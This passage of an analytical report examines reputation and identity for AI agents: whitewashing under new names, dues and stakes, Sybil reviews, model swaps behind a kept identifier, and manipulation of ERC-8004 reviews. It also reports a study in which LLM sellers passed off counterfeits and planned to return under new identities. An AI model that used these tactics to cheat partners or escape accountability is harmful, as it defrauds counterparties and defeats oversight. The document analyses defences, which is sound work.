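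If names were permanent, agents could sustain full cooperation by defecting for one period against anyone that had broken the rules. When names are free, an offender can return as a newcomer. Collective punishment, in which everyone defects after a single defection, would deter cheating even by agents that changed names, so newcomers could be fully trusted. But as in the models without records, a single mistake would end cooperation for good if the punishment were permanent, and in a large population mistakes are too frequent for shorter punishments to work either. A few malicious agents would cause the same problem.

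Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to pay dues. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, and so do two veterans in good standing. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with some probability d. A veteran that breaks these rules loses its standing, and its best option is to return under a new name and pay dues again.

To see how large d must be, suppose a veteran cheats and gains 1. With probability 1 − α it is still in the market next period, now as a newcomer. If it meets a veteran, which also has probability 1 − α, and that veteran claims dues, it gets −1 instead of 1. If it meets another newcomer, it loses the chance to claim dues itself, which would have been worth 1. Ignoring mistakes, cheating brings no gain if

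(1 − α)d[2(1 − α) + α] ≥ 1,

so the smallest sufficient value of d is 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

Veterans that meet newcomers make α(1 − α) of all moves. They defect in a share d of those moves, and each defection destroys 1 unit of value. The average payoff is therefore 1 − α(1 − α)d, which simplifies to

1 − α/(2 − α).

The last column applies the same convention to the running example's payoffs:

| Turnover per period (α) | How often veterans claim dues, b = 2 | Share of full cooperation achieved, b = 2 | The same share, b = 3 |
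|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 54% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 58% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 69% | 0.89 | 0.92 |

At b = 2, an agent loses about half a unit over its lifetime however long it lives, so the total loss depends mainly on how many newcomers arrive. Dues also lose less of the gain from cooperation than trust-building between pairs does. With δ = 0.9 and b = 3, one opening round of mutual defection loses 10 percent of that gain, compared with 4 percent for dues at the same average lifetime. Under dues, part of what the newcomer loses goes to the veteran, and a veteran keeps its good record after being cheated.

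Dues can take many forms. Friedman and Resnick mention that among online traders of playing cards, the person without a reputation had to send the first card. A new purchasing agent could similarly send its supplier report first and accept the risk of getting nothing back.

### Why no other convention does much better

Friedman and Resnick prove that dues are close to the best possible arrangement when new names are free. If turnover α is below 0.3, the population is large, and mistakes are rare, no equilibrium gives an average payoff noticeably above 1 − α/(2 − α).

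Veterans must expect to earn more than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again under new identities. The community has to treat newcomers worse all the time, including those that have done nothing wrong. Treating them worse only after somebody had cheated would be fairer, but it would do little to deter cheating in a large population. Somebody defects by mistake in almost every period, so one more defection would hardly change how the community treats newcomers in the next period.

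The proof also shows that veterans defecting against newcomers creates the necessary gap in earnings with the smallest total loss. Each such defection raises the veteran's payoff by 1 and lowers the newcomer's by 2. If newcomers defected against each other instead, they would lose and veterans would gain nothing.

A loss of 5 percent at α = 0.1 is small, so this is one of the better results for reciprocity in an open population. Dues achieve far more cooperation than Feldman and Chuang's discriminators, mainly because the records are better. Everyone can see that the rules allowed a veteran's defection against a newcomer, so the veteran keeps its good reputation.

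### Entry fees and who they keep out

An entry fee can replace dues without anyone having to defect. If the market divides the fees equally among its participants, an agent that stays for the average time gets its money back, but agents that leave sooner lose money, and others have a reason to stay after they have stopped being useful. The market's operator can avoid both problems by keeping the fees, but participants differ in how much a given fee matters to them.

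Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with rich and poor participants. With α = 0.1, full cooperation is worth 10 over an average lifetime. A poor participant feels the full weight of each unit it pays, while a rich one feels a hundredth of it. Cheating gains either of them 1, and with probability 0.9 they have to pay the fee again. The results are:

| Entry fee | Poor participants | Rich participants |
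|---|---|---|
| Below 1.11 | Join and cheat | Join and cheat |
| 1.11 to 10 | Join and cooperate | Join and cheat |
| 10 to 111 | Stay out | Join and cheat |
| Above 111 | Stay out | Join and cooperate |

No single fee gets both groups to join and cooperate, and a fee above 1,000 would keep the rich out too. Dues have a similar weakness when participants differ in how much they gain from the game.

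AI agents may differ even more in how many partners they deal with at once. Feldman and Chuang's threshold of 1.11 is for one partner. An agent with 1,000 partners could cheat them all in the same round and buy a single new name, so the name would have to cost more than 1,111 to deter this. An honest agent with ten partners expects to earn only 200 from them, so it would not pay that much.

People sometimes respond to fees that look too small to work. Kamei (2015), in *Endogenous Reputation Formation*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with a new random partner from the group each period. Mutual cooperation earned each player 25 points, and cheating a cooperator earned 30. Before each move, players could show or hide their identification number. In one version only a player's own partners could see its record, and in another the whole group could:

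| | Record visible to own partners | Record visible to whole group |
|---|---|---|
| How often players hid their number when hiding was free | 39.5% | 30.0% |
| Fall in cooperation compared with compulsory display | 31.9 points | 18.6 points |
| How often players hid their number for a fee of 2 points | 3.3% | 2.9% |

The fee was less than half the 5 points players could gain by defecting, but it brought cooperation back to about the level seen when they couldn't hide. Players who hid rarely cooperated, and their partners were more likely to defect against them. Kamei suggests that paying to hide would look even more suspicious than hiding for free. The fee might work less well against whitewashers, because they look like honest newcomers, whereas Kamei's players could see that somebody was hiding.

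A bond costs honest agents less than a fee does because an agent forfeits it only for misconduct. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees to bonds because a bond requires a central authority to judge misconduct, and many Internet users distrusted such authorities. They also proposed once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, which an agent could not replace at any price.

### When a good name is worth betraying

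So far, each act of cheating has brought the same gain, but a good reputation attracts more business, which gives an agent more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can serve its clients honestly or take their money once and start again from a penalised position.

Suppose a purchasing agent handles clients' payments and keeps a fee of 6 percent. If it betrays them, it can take 70 percent of a month's business. Returning under a new name costs $5,000, and the new name attracts only $1,000 of business a month. The agent values next month's income at 90 percent of this month's. These are Gatta and colleagues' baseline values, scaled so that the best possible reputation brings in $100,000 a month:

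| Monthly business | Value of staying honest | Value of betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $9,540 |
| $44,600 | $26,760 | $26,760 |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $65,540 |

The agent is trustworthy while its business is small, but cheating becomes profitable once that business exceeds about $44,600 a month. Clients that rely on its reputation would trust it most when it could gain the most by cheating them.

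Let f be the fee, θ the share the agent can steal and β the value of next month's income relative to this month's. An extra dollar of monthly business adds f/(1 − β) to the value of staying honest and θ to the value of betrayal. Temptation therefore rises with reputation if

θ(1 − β) > f.

In the example, 0.7 × 0.1 is 0.07, just above the fee of 0.06. If the agent valued next month's income at 95 percent of this month's, the product would be 0.035, below the fee. A better reputation would then make the agent more honest, and betrayal would never be profitable. The condition determines whether temptation rises or falls with reputation. Whether betrayal is profitable also depends on the cost of returning and on how much business the new name attracts.

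These formulas assume that reputations hardly change, so an agent under a new name never rebuilds its business. Gatta and colleagues also solved the model numerically for reputations that change faster, and found the formulas less accurate. In some cases, a better reputation raised temptation at some levels and lowered it at others.

Having to start again under a new name can deter cheating more than a lower score on the old one. An average based on 1,000 good ratings hardly moves after one betrayal, so the old name may still bring in business, while a new name starts with almost none. In the numerical results, betrayal was generally profitable in fewer situations when cheats had to start again. A cheat who can use either name will keep whichever is worth more, so a market can force a new start by making a serious betrayal ruin the old name, for example with a prominent warning instead of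 one more bad rating.

### What a stake costs honest agents

The agent can also put up a stake, a deposit that it forfeits if it cheats. Suppose the stake is 10 percent of the agent's monthly business, and locking up the money costs 3 percent of the stake each month. At $100,000 of business a month, the stake lowers the value of staying honest from $60,000 to $57,000 and the value of betrayal from $65,540 to $55,513, so honesty becomes the better choice. A stake of $10,000 is enough to deter a theft of $70,000 because the agent would also lose its future business. If the operator plans to shut the agent down after this month, the agent has no future business to lose, and the stake has to be about $66,000.

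A stake that grows with an agent's business also avoids the main problem with a fixed entry fee, since a small honest agent deposits little. But locking up a stake makes honest work less profitable. Losing a dollar once is equivalent to losing 1 − β dollars every month, which is 10 cents in the example. A larger stake always reduces temptation if locking up a dollar costs less than that each month, but it can increase temptation for agents with a lot of business if the cost is higher. Even then, in the slow-reputation case, a larger stake never makes betrayal profitable where it wasn't before, provided the fee covers the cost of the deposit.

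Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. They make each piece of business less profitable, so an agent has less to gain from working hard to attract more. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents betrayal. Paying interest on stakes would also help.

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested deposits in a simulated market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a good product and $6 by passing off a cheap product as a good one. Sellers could attach an $8 deposit to a claim of high quality, and a buyer who proved the claim false received the deposit, minus a $1 charge. With a deposit attached, cheating earns a seller less on average than honesty if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

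With ratings alone, an average of 45.8 of 357 sales per run were counterfeit, compared with 14.0 of about 462 when sellers could also offer deposits. But when the researchers told sellers that a price war was under way, counterfeits were about as common with deposits as without.

The researchers also questioned sellers about their plans. In the market with ratings alone, 63.4 percent showed an intention to shed bad reviews by returning under a new identity. Yet bad reviews didn't reduce their sales, because buyers could afford everything on offer and bought all of it. The sellers may have been repeating a familiar tactic without working out whether it would be profitable. The experiment is also a weak test of ratings, because ratings can discipline sellers only if buyers turn some of them away.

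### Deleting entries and selling names

A whitewasher loses the good entries in its record along with the bad ones. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) instead studies agents that can delete single entries, as restaurants do when they bribe customers to withdraw bad reviews. Partners see the remaining entries but not how many dealings the agent has had.

An agent that can delete its latest entry can always keep its current record, so its prospects never get worse. It cooperates only while another good entry would improve them, and after that it defects every time. Longer lives usually make reciprocity easier, but here, if agents live long enough, most of them reach this stage and almost none cooperate.

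Agents with intermediate lifespans can sustain some cooperation if helping a defector costs less than helping a cooperator. In the donation game both cost c, so Pei's results rule out any cooperation that would survive small private differences in the agents' payoffs. A record that also showed the total number of dealings would reveal that entries were missing.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that AI agents might erase or falsify their records if nobody builds a robust system for keeping them. It also asks whether agents should be able to trade records. An agent that plans to cheat could buy a good record to skip the period in which newcomers have to earn trust. But an agent about to leave the market would have a reason to behave well until the end, because it could sell its good record. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Steven Tadelis in which such sales have this effect.

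### Many names at the same time

In a Sybil attack, one actor controls many identities and can use several at once to vouch for each other. A whitewasher can work with one identity at a time, replacing it after each offence. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists these as separate threats, along with oscillation, in which an actor builds a good reputation and then exploits it, as Gatta and colleagues' agent does when it betrays its clients.

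Distrust of newcomers works against whitewashers because they always start with an empty record, but a Sybil attacker can manufacture an established record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that registers many identities and has them endorse each other. Another agent that checks the attacker's reputation sees what looks like a widely used, well-reviewed partner.

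Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent helps only partners that cooperated in at least 90 percent of their recorded encounters. An operator with two names can record nine acts of help from the first to the second for every real partner the first one cheats. The first name's rating stays at 90 percent, so the operator never needs to whitewash. Where agents can choose their partners, an operator can also have its established names collect the dues from its new ones, so it loses nothing overall.

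Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority that certifies identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate them. The authority would have to ensure that each participant received exactly one identity, which is much harder than issuing certificates.

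Other defences limit what false identities can achieve. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes tracing trust through a network in which each agent limits how much it will risk on others. Suppose the hospital's agent trusts the hotel's agent, and the hotel's agent will risk at most 2 units on a group of identities that nobody else trusts. The hospital's agent can then lose at most 2 units to that group through the hotel's agent, however many identities the group contains.

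*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to payment records, rating a provider by its links to providers the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20 percent of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than in a standard system based on similarities between buyers. That cost should stop small frauds, but an agent that can steal 70 percent of the money it handles might still find an attack worthwhile. Honest newcomers also start with no links, so they have to earn trust slowly, much as they do when they pay dues.

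### What changes when agents can be copied

The three models of whitewashing make different assumptions about records, newcomers and the gain from cheating:

| | Feldman and Chuang | Friedman and Resnick | Gatta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What partners can see | Their own past dealings, or an image score | Every identifier's full history | A score and the depth of the track record |
| Gain from cheating once | Fixed | Fixed | Grows with reputation |
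| What a new name costs | Nothing, or a fixed price | Dues or an entry fee | Re-entry costs and lost business |
| Honest newcomers | None after the start | A share α in each period | Not modelled |

None of them includes an operator that runs agents under several names at once, although copying software makes that easy. A copy is also as capable as the original from the start, so it loses only the old record.

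Feldman and Chuang's model fits small, frequent favours such as supplier reports. The market's rules then have to set the model's price for a new name, because copying the agent costs almost nothing. It also matters whether newcomers have to pay money or wait. If a market makes every newcomer wait 30 days, an operator can register 1,000 names today and have them all ready in 30 days. The operator would have to do 1,000 times as much work for 1,000 names as for one if each newcomer had to give real help to veterans that the operator doesn't control.

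Friedman and Resnick's model is the only one with a steady flow of honest newcomers, which an open market of AI agents would certainly have. But its favourable results depend on moderate turnover. In their game, dues no longer deter cheating when turnover exceeds 38 percent per period, even if veterans claim them at every opportunity. With the running example's payoffs, the limit is 50 percent. If operators start a new copy under a new name for every job, turnover is close to 100 percent, so a record has to belong to something that lasts longer than the copy.

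Gatta and colleagues' model is the closest match for agents that handle other people's money. In the model, copying can make betrayal more tempting, because customers who leave one agent may unknowingly move to another with the same operator. If the operator has no other agents, an agent with $40,000 of business a month would stay honest, since honesty is worth $24,000 to it and betrayal $23,540. If another of the operator's agents picks up a tenth of the lost business, betrayal is worth $25,700. Customers can avoid returning to the same operator only if they know it runs both agents.

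## What registries and persistent identities would change

An agent registry is a directory that gives AI agents identifiers and may link them to an operator, a description or a record of conduct. If the identifiers are persistent, meaning that holders cannot easily discard and replace them, an operator can no longer escape a bad record by renaming its agent. How much this helps reciprocity depends on what the identifier refers to. A purchasing agent, for example, involves a running program, a model, a company that operates it and a company that built it, and any of these can change while the others stay the same.

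### What an identifier can attach to

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of a system, roughly one chat session with one user. Two instances of the same model can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one. The identifier has one part shared by all instances of a system and one part unique to the instance. It can also link to past incidents and to the instance that created this one. If a scammer's agent starts sub-agents at several companies to make phone calls, the links between instances help the police trace the calls to the original agent.

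For reciprocity, a single session is usually too short. The hospital's purchasing agent gains little from the record of a session that ended yesterday. Identifiers at other levels last longer, but they pool the conduct of more agents:

| Identifier attached to | Who shares the record | What ends the record |
|---|---|---|
| Running instance | One session | The end of the session |
| Model version | Every copy of the model, whoever runs it | The next update |
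| Operator | All agents that one company or person runs | The operator's exit |
| Developer | All agents built on the developer's models | The developer's exit |

A record attached to a model version gives each operator little reason to behave well. If 1,000 operators of equal size share the record, one that cheats keeps the whole gain and bears about a thousandth of the damage. The record also predicts behavior poorly, since a different prompt can make a cooperative agent aggressive. Operators choose the prompts, receive the gains and remain when models are updated, so a record deters cheating best when it is attached to the operator. Partners still need to know the model version, because evidence about an old version may not apply to a new one.

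*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls the link between an agent and a legal person "identity binding" and compares it to a car's licence plate. An intermediary could keep the operator's name private and reveal it only when a victim takes legal action.

### When the model changes and the name stays

Suppose the hotel chain's purchasing agent has sent an honest report in all 900 of its recorded encounters. Developer B then replaces the model behind it with one that never sends reports, but the agent keeps its name and record. If other agents help any partner that has cooperated at least 90 percent of the time, the new model can cheat 101 of them and collect 303 units before they stop helping. If they count only the last 20 encounters, it can cheat three partners and collect 9 units. A partner that plays tit-for-tat and relies on its own experience loses 1 unit and then stops helping.

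Long records also cause trouble for a developer that has fixed a bad agent. If the old model had defected in all 900 encounters, the new one would need to help 8,100 times to raise the agent's lifetime cooperation rate to 90 percent, but only 18 times if partners looked at just the last 20 encounters. A developer facing 8,100 would do better to rename the agent, even if it didn't intend to cheat anyone.

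Chan and colleagues propose changing the system's part of the identifier whenever the underlying model changes. A fine-tuned version would also get a new identifier, with a link to the original. Partners could then see that their evidence predates the change and decide how much to rely on it. In the running example (b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9), the hospital's agent should try cooperating with the new model unless it is more than 95 percent sure that the model is a defector, because it stands to gain 20 if the model reciprocates and to lose 1 if it doesn't.

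Treating every new version as a complete newcomer would be wasteful. Suppose 5 percent of agents leave in each period and operators give a tenth of the remaining agents a new model. Newcomers then make up 14.5 percent of the population instead of 5 percent. If newcomers have to pay dues, the population loses 5.4 percent of the gain from cooperation instead of 1.7 percent.

Version labels help only if developers keep them up to date. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that describes the system. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate version of the problem, in which an operator registers a valid identifier, earns a good reputation and then secretly swaps the model. Common industry practice leaves this possible. According to *AI Identity* (2026), standards bodies mostly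 treat agents as workloads, meaning programs running on a company's servers. Ramil and colleagues point out that a workload identifier shows which server process is running but not which model it uses.

Ramil and colleagues propose comparing an agent's behaviour over time with what its declared model should do. *AI Identity* rules out behaviour as an identity signal because the same agent can act differently when given the same prompt. Statistics over many actions might still reveal that the model has been swapped, even if no single action would. But an operator could choose a replacement that behaves normally in routine dealings and defects only when a lot of money is at stake. A comparison based on routine dealings would miss it.

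Cryptography offers a stricter check. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) makes the program file itself the identity and uses cryptographic proofs to show that this file did the work. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that special hardware can also certify that an output came from running a particular program on a particular input, while keeping the program secret. The hospital's agent could then confirm that it is dealing with the same program as last month, but it still wouldn't know whether that program reciprocates. Every bug fix would also produce a new identity, so partners would need the operator's name to connect one version with the next.

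### The registries that exist

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares several systems for listing and identifying agents. The table covers four of them as of 2025 and adds ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on blockchains (public ledgers that many computers maintain together). ERC-8004 went live in January 2026.

| System | Who vouches for an entry | What it contains | What a new identity takes |
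|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | GitHub confirms the publisher's account; a domain check protects names based on web domains | Descriptions and versions of servers that give agents access to tools | A GitHub account, plus a domain for domain-based names |
| A2A Agent Cards | The operator describes its own agent; a web certificate confirms the server's address | Skills, address and accepted login methods | A web address for the card |
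| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | The organisation that runs the directory | The organisation's agents and its access policies | An entry in that directory |
| NANDA | Whoever signs the credentials | Signed claims about the agent | Whatever the signers require |
| ERC-8004 | Nobody | The owner, a link to a description, and feedback | A transaction fee |

The MCP Registry and Agent Cards mainly help agents find services. An operator can get a new GitHub account for free and a new web address for very little, so neither system does much to stop whitewashing. Entra makes it harder for an agent to change names inside one company, but an outside partner has to trust that company's administrators. The value of a NANDA entry depends on who signed it. ERC-8004 comes closest to supporting indirect reciprocity, because it includes a public register of feedback on agents' performance.

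Public bodies have yet to settle basic questions about agent identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the US standards agency NIST asks whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or change with each task, and whether to tie identities to hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a demonstration project.

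The European Union seems to be moving toward identifiers for operators. The European Commission proposed European Business Wallets in November 2025, and the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation on the establishment of European Business Wallets* (2026) shows that member states were still negotiating the text in June 2026. Biometric Update's *EU Council advances business wallet framework for corporate digital identity* reports that a company could use such a wallet to prove its identity online and manage who may represent it. WE BUILD, a consortium that is testing EU wallets, argues in *Trusted Identities for AI Agents* (2026) that paying and receiving agents should be able to verify each other and the people or merchants behind them.

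Regulated finance already works much like this. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, notes that a bank has to check the customer and settle who is liable before an agent can become a counterparty. In blockchain finance, by contrast, a program can trade from an address that nobody has checked. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged in November 2025 that it was too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale. ERC-8004 has since provided some of the first measurements.

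### What ERC-8004 has recorded so far

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid description and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
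| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The total has grown quickly from 173,473 agents. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains in data that now run to 1 September 2026, and *AgentValve* reports more than 550,000 by October. But most of the entries that Xiong and colleagues examined were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 percent had no link to a description. Owners who add a missing link usually do so within a day, so most of these entries will probably stay empty.

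Ownership is also concentrated. The top 1 percent of wallets hold 58.5 percent of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9 percent on Base. Some of these wallets belong to platforms that register agents for other people, and one such platform transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities. The number of registrations is therefore a poor measure of how many independent agents, or even operators, there are.

The reviews are more worrying for reciprocity. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 reviews, an average of 387 each. On Base, a single reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. The contract that stores reviews blocks owners from rating their own agents, but they can get around this by using a new wallet. Between 98.7 and 100 percent of reviews on the three blockchains included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, so readers can't tell whether the reviewer ever dealt with the agent.

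Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same original source of money. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a platform might fund wallets for many unrelated users. But the largest groups also gave agent after agent the same few scores and the same labels, which looks like automated reviewing. Among agents that also had unflagged reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

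A single review can change an agent's score by almost any amount, because the contract accepts numbers of up to 39 digits and its summary function takes a plain average. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one more review of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

Capping review scores at 100 would prevent this but not manipulation in general. If an agent has n reviews averaging m, raising the average to t takes n(t − m)/(100 − t) perfect reviews. With ten reviews averaging 50, it takes 40 perfect ones to reach 90. Most agents have far fewer reviews and higher averages, and one perfect review is enough for the median agent. On Base, a review costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent there had received $0.70 in payments.

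Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median. A single extreme review has little effect on the median of a long list, but rated agents on Base have about four reviews each, and an attacker could outvote four honest reviews with five false ones for less than two cents. They also recommend requiring proof of payment, which would make false reviews more expensive. An operator could still pay its own agent from a second wallet, so a registry also needs a way to count independent reviewers.

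### One identifier per person

Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to limit people to one name without revealing who they are. A registrar issues each person at most one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each "arena", such as an auction site or a group of support forums. People can still take part under ordinary names, but everyone defects against those names. Using a once-in-a-lifetime identifier therefore commits a person to keeping it.

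In equilibrium, nobody uses an ordinary name. Apart from mistakes, everyone cooperates fully, as they would if names were permanent, and newcomers don't have to accept poor treatment while they build a reputation. Unlike an entry fee, the scheme doesn't keep poorer participants out.

The registrar has to know who is applying so it can refuse a second request, but it doesn't need to know which identifier the applicant will use. Friedman and Resnick hide the identifier from the registrar with a blind signature, which they explain using an envelope and carbon paper. The applicant writes a new identifier on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. The registrar checks the applicant's name against its list and then signs the envelope too, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. The applicant takes out the letter, which is now a certified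 identifier that the registrar has never seen.

In the electronic version, the applicant hides the identifier by multiplying it by a secret factor. The following example uses RSA, a common signature method, with numbers far too small to be secure. Suppose the registrar signs a number by raising it to the seventh power and keeping the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it and taking the remainder again.

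An applicant chooses the identifier 5 and the secret factor 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the registrar 7, the remainder after dividing by 33. The registrar signs 7 and returns 28. The applicant divides by 2 and gets 14, which is a valid signature for 5 because 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The registrar has seen only 7 and 28. It might still guess the identifier if a new one appears right after a request, so applicants should wait a random time before using theirs.

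### What "one per person" could mean for agents

The scheme works because people can't copy themselves. It would limit nothing if every copy of a piece of software got its own identifier. Allowing one identifier per person would set a limit, but all the agents that a person runs in an arena would have to share it. If one of a person's 1,000 agents cheated a partner, others could refuse to deal with all 1,000. That would give the person a strong reason to prevent cheating, but a single malfunction would do just as much damage.

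Most commercial agents will work for companies, and one person can found many companies. A limit of one identifier per company therefore acts like an entry fee equal to the cost of founding another company. To deter whitewashing in the running example, a new name must cost more than 1.11 units for every partner an operator can cheat at once. If founding a company costs the equivalent of 500 units, the limit deters only operators with fewer than 450 partners. A registrar could try to trace each company to its owners, but it would need far more information, and a large company may have thousands of owners.

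Hiding the operator from the registrar also makes legal action harder. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that partners will be more willing to deal with an agent if they can seek compensation from someone. With a blind signature, even the registrar can't tell who holds the identifier, so the worst penalty is exclusion from the arena. That may be enough when agents exchange supplier reports, but not when an agent can disappear with its clients' money. A registrar for payment agents would probably need to keep the operators' names.

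### What persistence repairs

Persistent identifiers fix whitewashing most directly. Agents recognise every partner that returns, so the condition for cooperation is δ > c/b again.

Persistent identifiers can add more cooperation when new names appear often. With 10 percent turnover in the running example, a market with dues for newcomers already achieves 96 percent of full cooperation, so persistent identifiers can add only 4 percentage points. With 40 percent turnover, the same market achieves 82 percent, so they can add up to 18 points. They add the most when operators start a new copy of an agent for every job, provided the record follows the operator, because turnover then falls to the rate at which operators enter and leave.

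Persistent identities can also make records more usable, and for this purpose they may matter more for reviewers than for the agents they review. If each operator had one identifier and a registry counted only that operator's latest review of each agent, 1,181 reviews from one source would count once. Two operators could still agree to praise each other's agents, but someone who wanted to outvote 50 honest reviewers would have to recruit more than 50 accomplices, which is much harder than opening that many wallets.

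### What persistence leaves unsolved

Persistent identifiers don't stop indirect invasion, because tit-for-tat agents and unconditional cooperators have identical records as long as everyone cooperates. The population can therefore drift toward unconditional cooperation even when the registry's entries are accurate and long-standing.

In theory, a certificate could state how an agent responds to defection. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes certificates for an agent's behaviour, but warns that it may be difficult to say anything useful about whether an agent will ever break a rule. Certifying a short program that decides how to respond would be easier than certifying a language model. But visibly labelling an agent as one that always helps would also make it easier for defectors to find agents to exploit.

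Once some defectors have arrived, public records could have the same effect by showing which agents keep helping partners that never help back. A defector that deals only with those agents doesn't have to wait for them to make up 63 percent of the population, as it would with random matching.

Defectors that can pick their victims exploit unconditional cooperators and leave tit-for-tat agents alone. This is bad for the users of the exploited agents, but it could protect reciprocity, because unconditional cooperators lose ground while they are still rare and the defectors then run out of victims. The protection fails if developers keep supplying unconditional cooperators despite their losses.

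Observers can share a record and still disagree about what it means. For example, those that use image scoring and those that use stern judging disagree about an agent that refused to help a recipient in bad standing. A registry can reduce some disagreements by recording the recipient's standing at the time, so that all observers have the same facts. A registry that publishes a single score has to choose one norm for the whole market.

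ERC-8004 lets reviewers choose what their numbers measure and which scale to use, and the resulting data is close to unusable. Reviewers have used the same field for ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Even among Ethereum reviews labeled "review", the median was 4 and the highest was 100, because reviewers had used two different scales.

A permanent record doesn't deter an agent from cheating if it is about to leave the market. Friedman and Resnick avoid this problem by assuming that participants don't know in advance when they will leave. But an operator that has decided to shut down an agent does know, and it may have spent years building the trust that makes a final betrayal worthwhile. A deposit that the operator forfeits if the agent cheats can deter this.

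### Names for sale

An operator that is leaving could also sell its identity, which gives it a reason to keep cooperating until the sale. ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens, and an agent's feedback stays with its token when the owner changes.

How an identity is used after a sale depends on which buyer will pay the most for it. Suppose newcomers must send ten reports without return before anyone helps them. An honest buyer would pay up to 10 for the identity with 900 good entries, to skip this stage. If partners judge by lifetime averages, a buyer that plans to cheat would pay up to 303 and outbid the honest buyer. If partners look only at the last 20 encounters, the cheat would pay no more than 9, so the honest buyer would get the identity.

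Transfers on a blockchain are public, so partners could treat an identity as new whenever its owner changes. But then nobody would pay for an identity's good reputation, and an owner planning to sell would lose its reason to behave well until the sale. Some sales also don't appear in the registry, because an operator can hand over the secret key that controls the identity or sell the whole company.

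Identifiers tied to one person are harder to sell, but their owners can still lend them. Chan and colleagues expect people to hesitate before lending an identifier, because the borrower could damage it permanently. Someone who no longer needs the identifier would have less reason to hesitate.

### Who bears the costs

Anyone who meets an agent repeatedly under the same identifier can connect those encounters. Chan and colleagues compare this to cookies, the small files that let companies follow people across websites. A supplier could use the identifier of the hospital's agent to learn how often the hospital runs short of a drug, and time its price increases accordingly. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could use leaked activity logs to find valuable targets and plant malicious instructions on the websites a particular agent visits.

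Separate arenas limit this tracking but also limit accountability. If the hospital's agent uses different identifiers for drugs and office supplies, nobody can combine the histories, and a bad reputation in one market doesn't follow it to the other. Friedman and Resnick expect narrower arenas where people care more about privacy. For AI agents, broad arenas make the most sense where a single betrayal does serious harm, as with payments.

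Requiring long records gives established operators an advantage. Suppose partners trust only operators with at least 900 recorded encounters. An operator whose 1,000 agents each have one encounter a day can qualify on the first day, while an operator with one such agent needs about two and a half years. Requiring fewer encounters narrows the gap, and so does using the percentage of encounters that were cooperative instead of the number.

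Chan and colleagues focus on identifiers that large companies issue for the systems they run, and acknowledge that people who run their own agents might lose access to services or have to become customers of such a company. They suggest a free, automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. This would give small developers access, but free identifiers don't deter whitewashing unless someone also checks that each applicant gets only one.

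Whoever makes that check has considerable power. If registrars competed, people could collect an identifier from each unless the registrars shared their lists of applicants, so Friedman and Resnick expect a monopoly. They propose auctioning the role under a contract that fixes the price and service, with regular audits. Audits may also have to cover how carefully the registrar checks applicants. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checking. One study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites.

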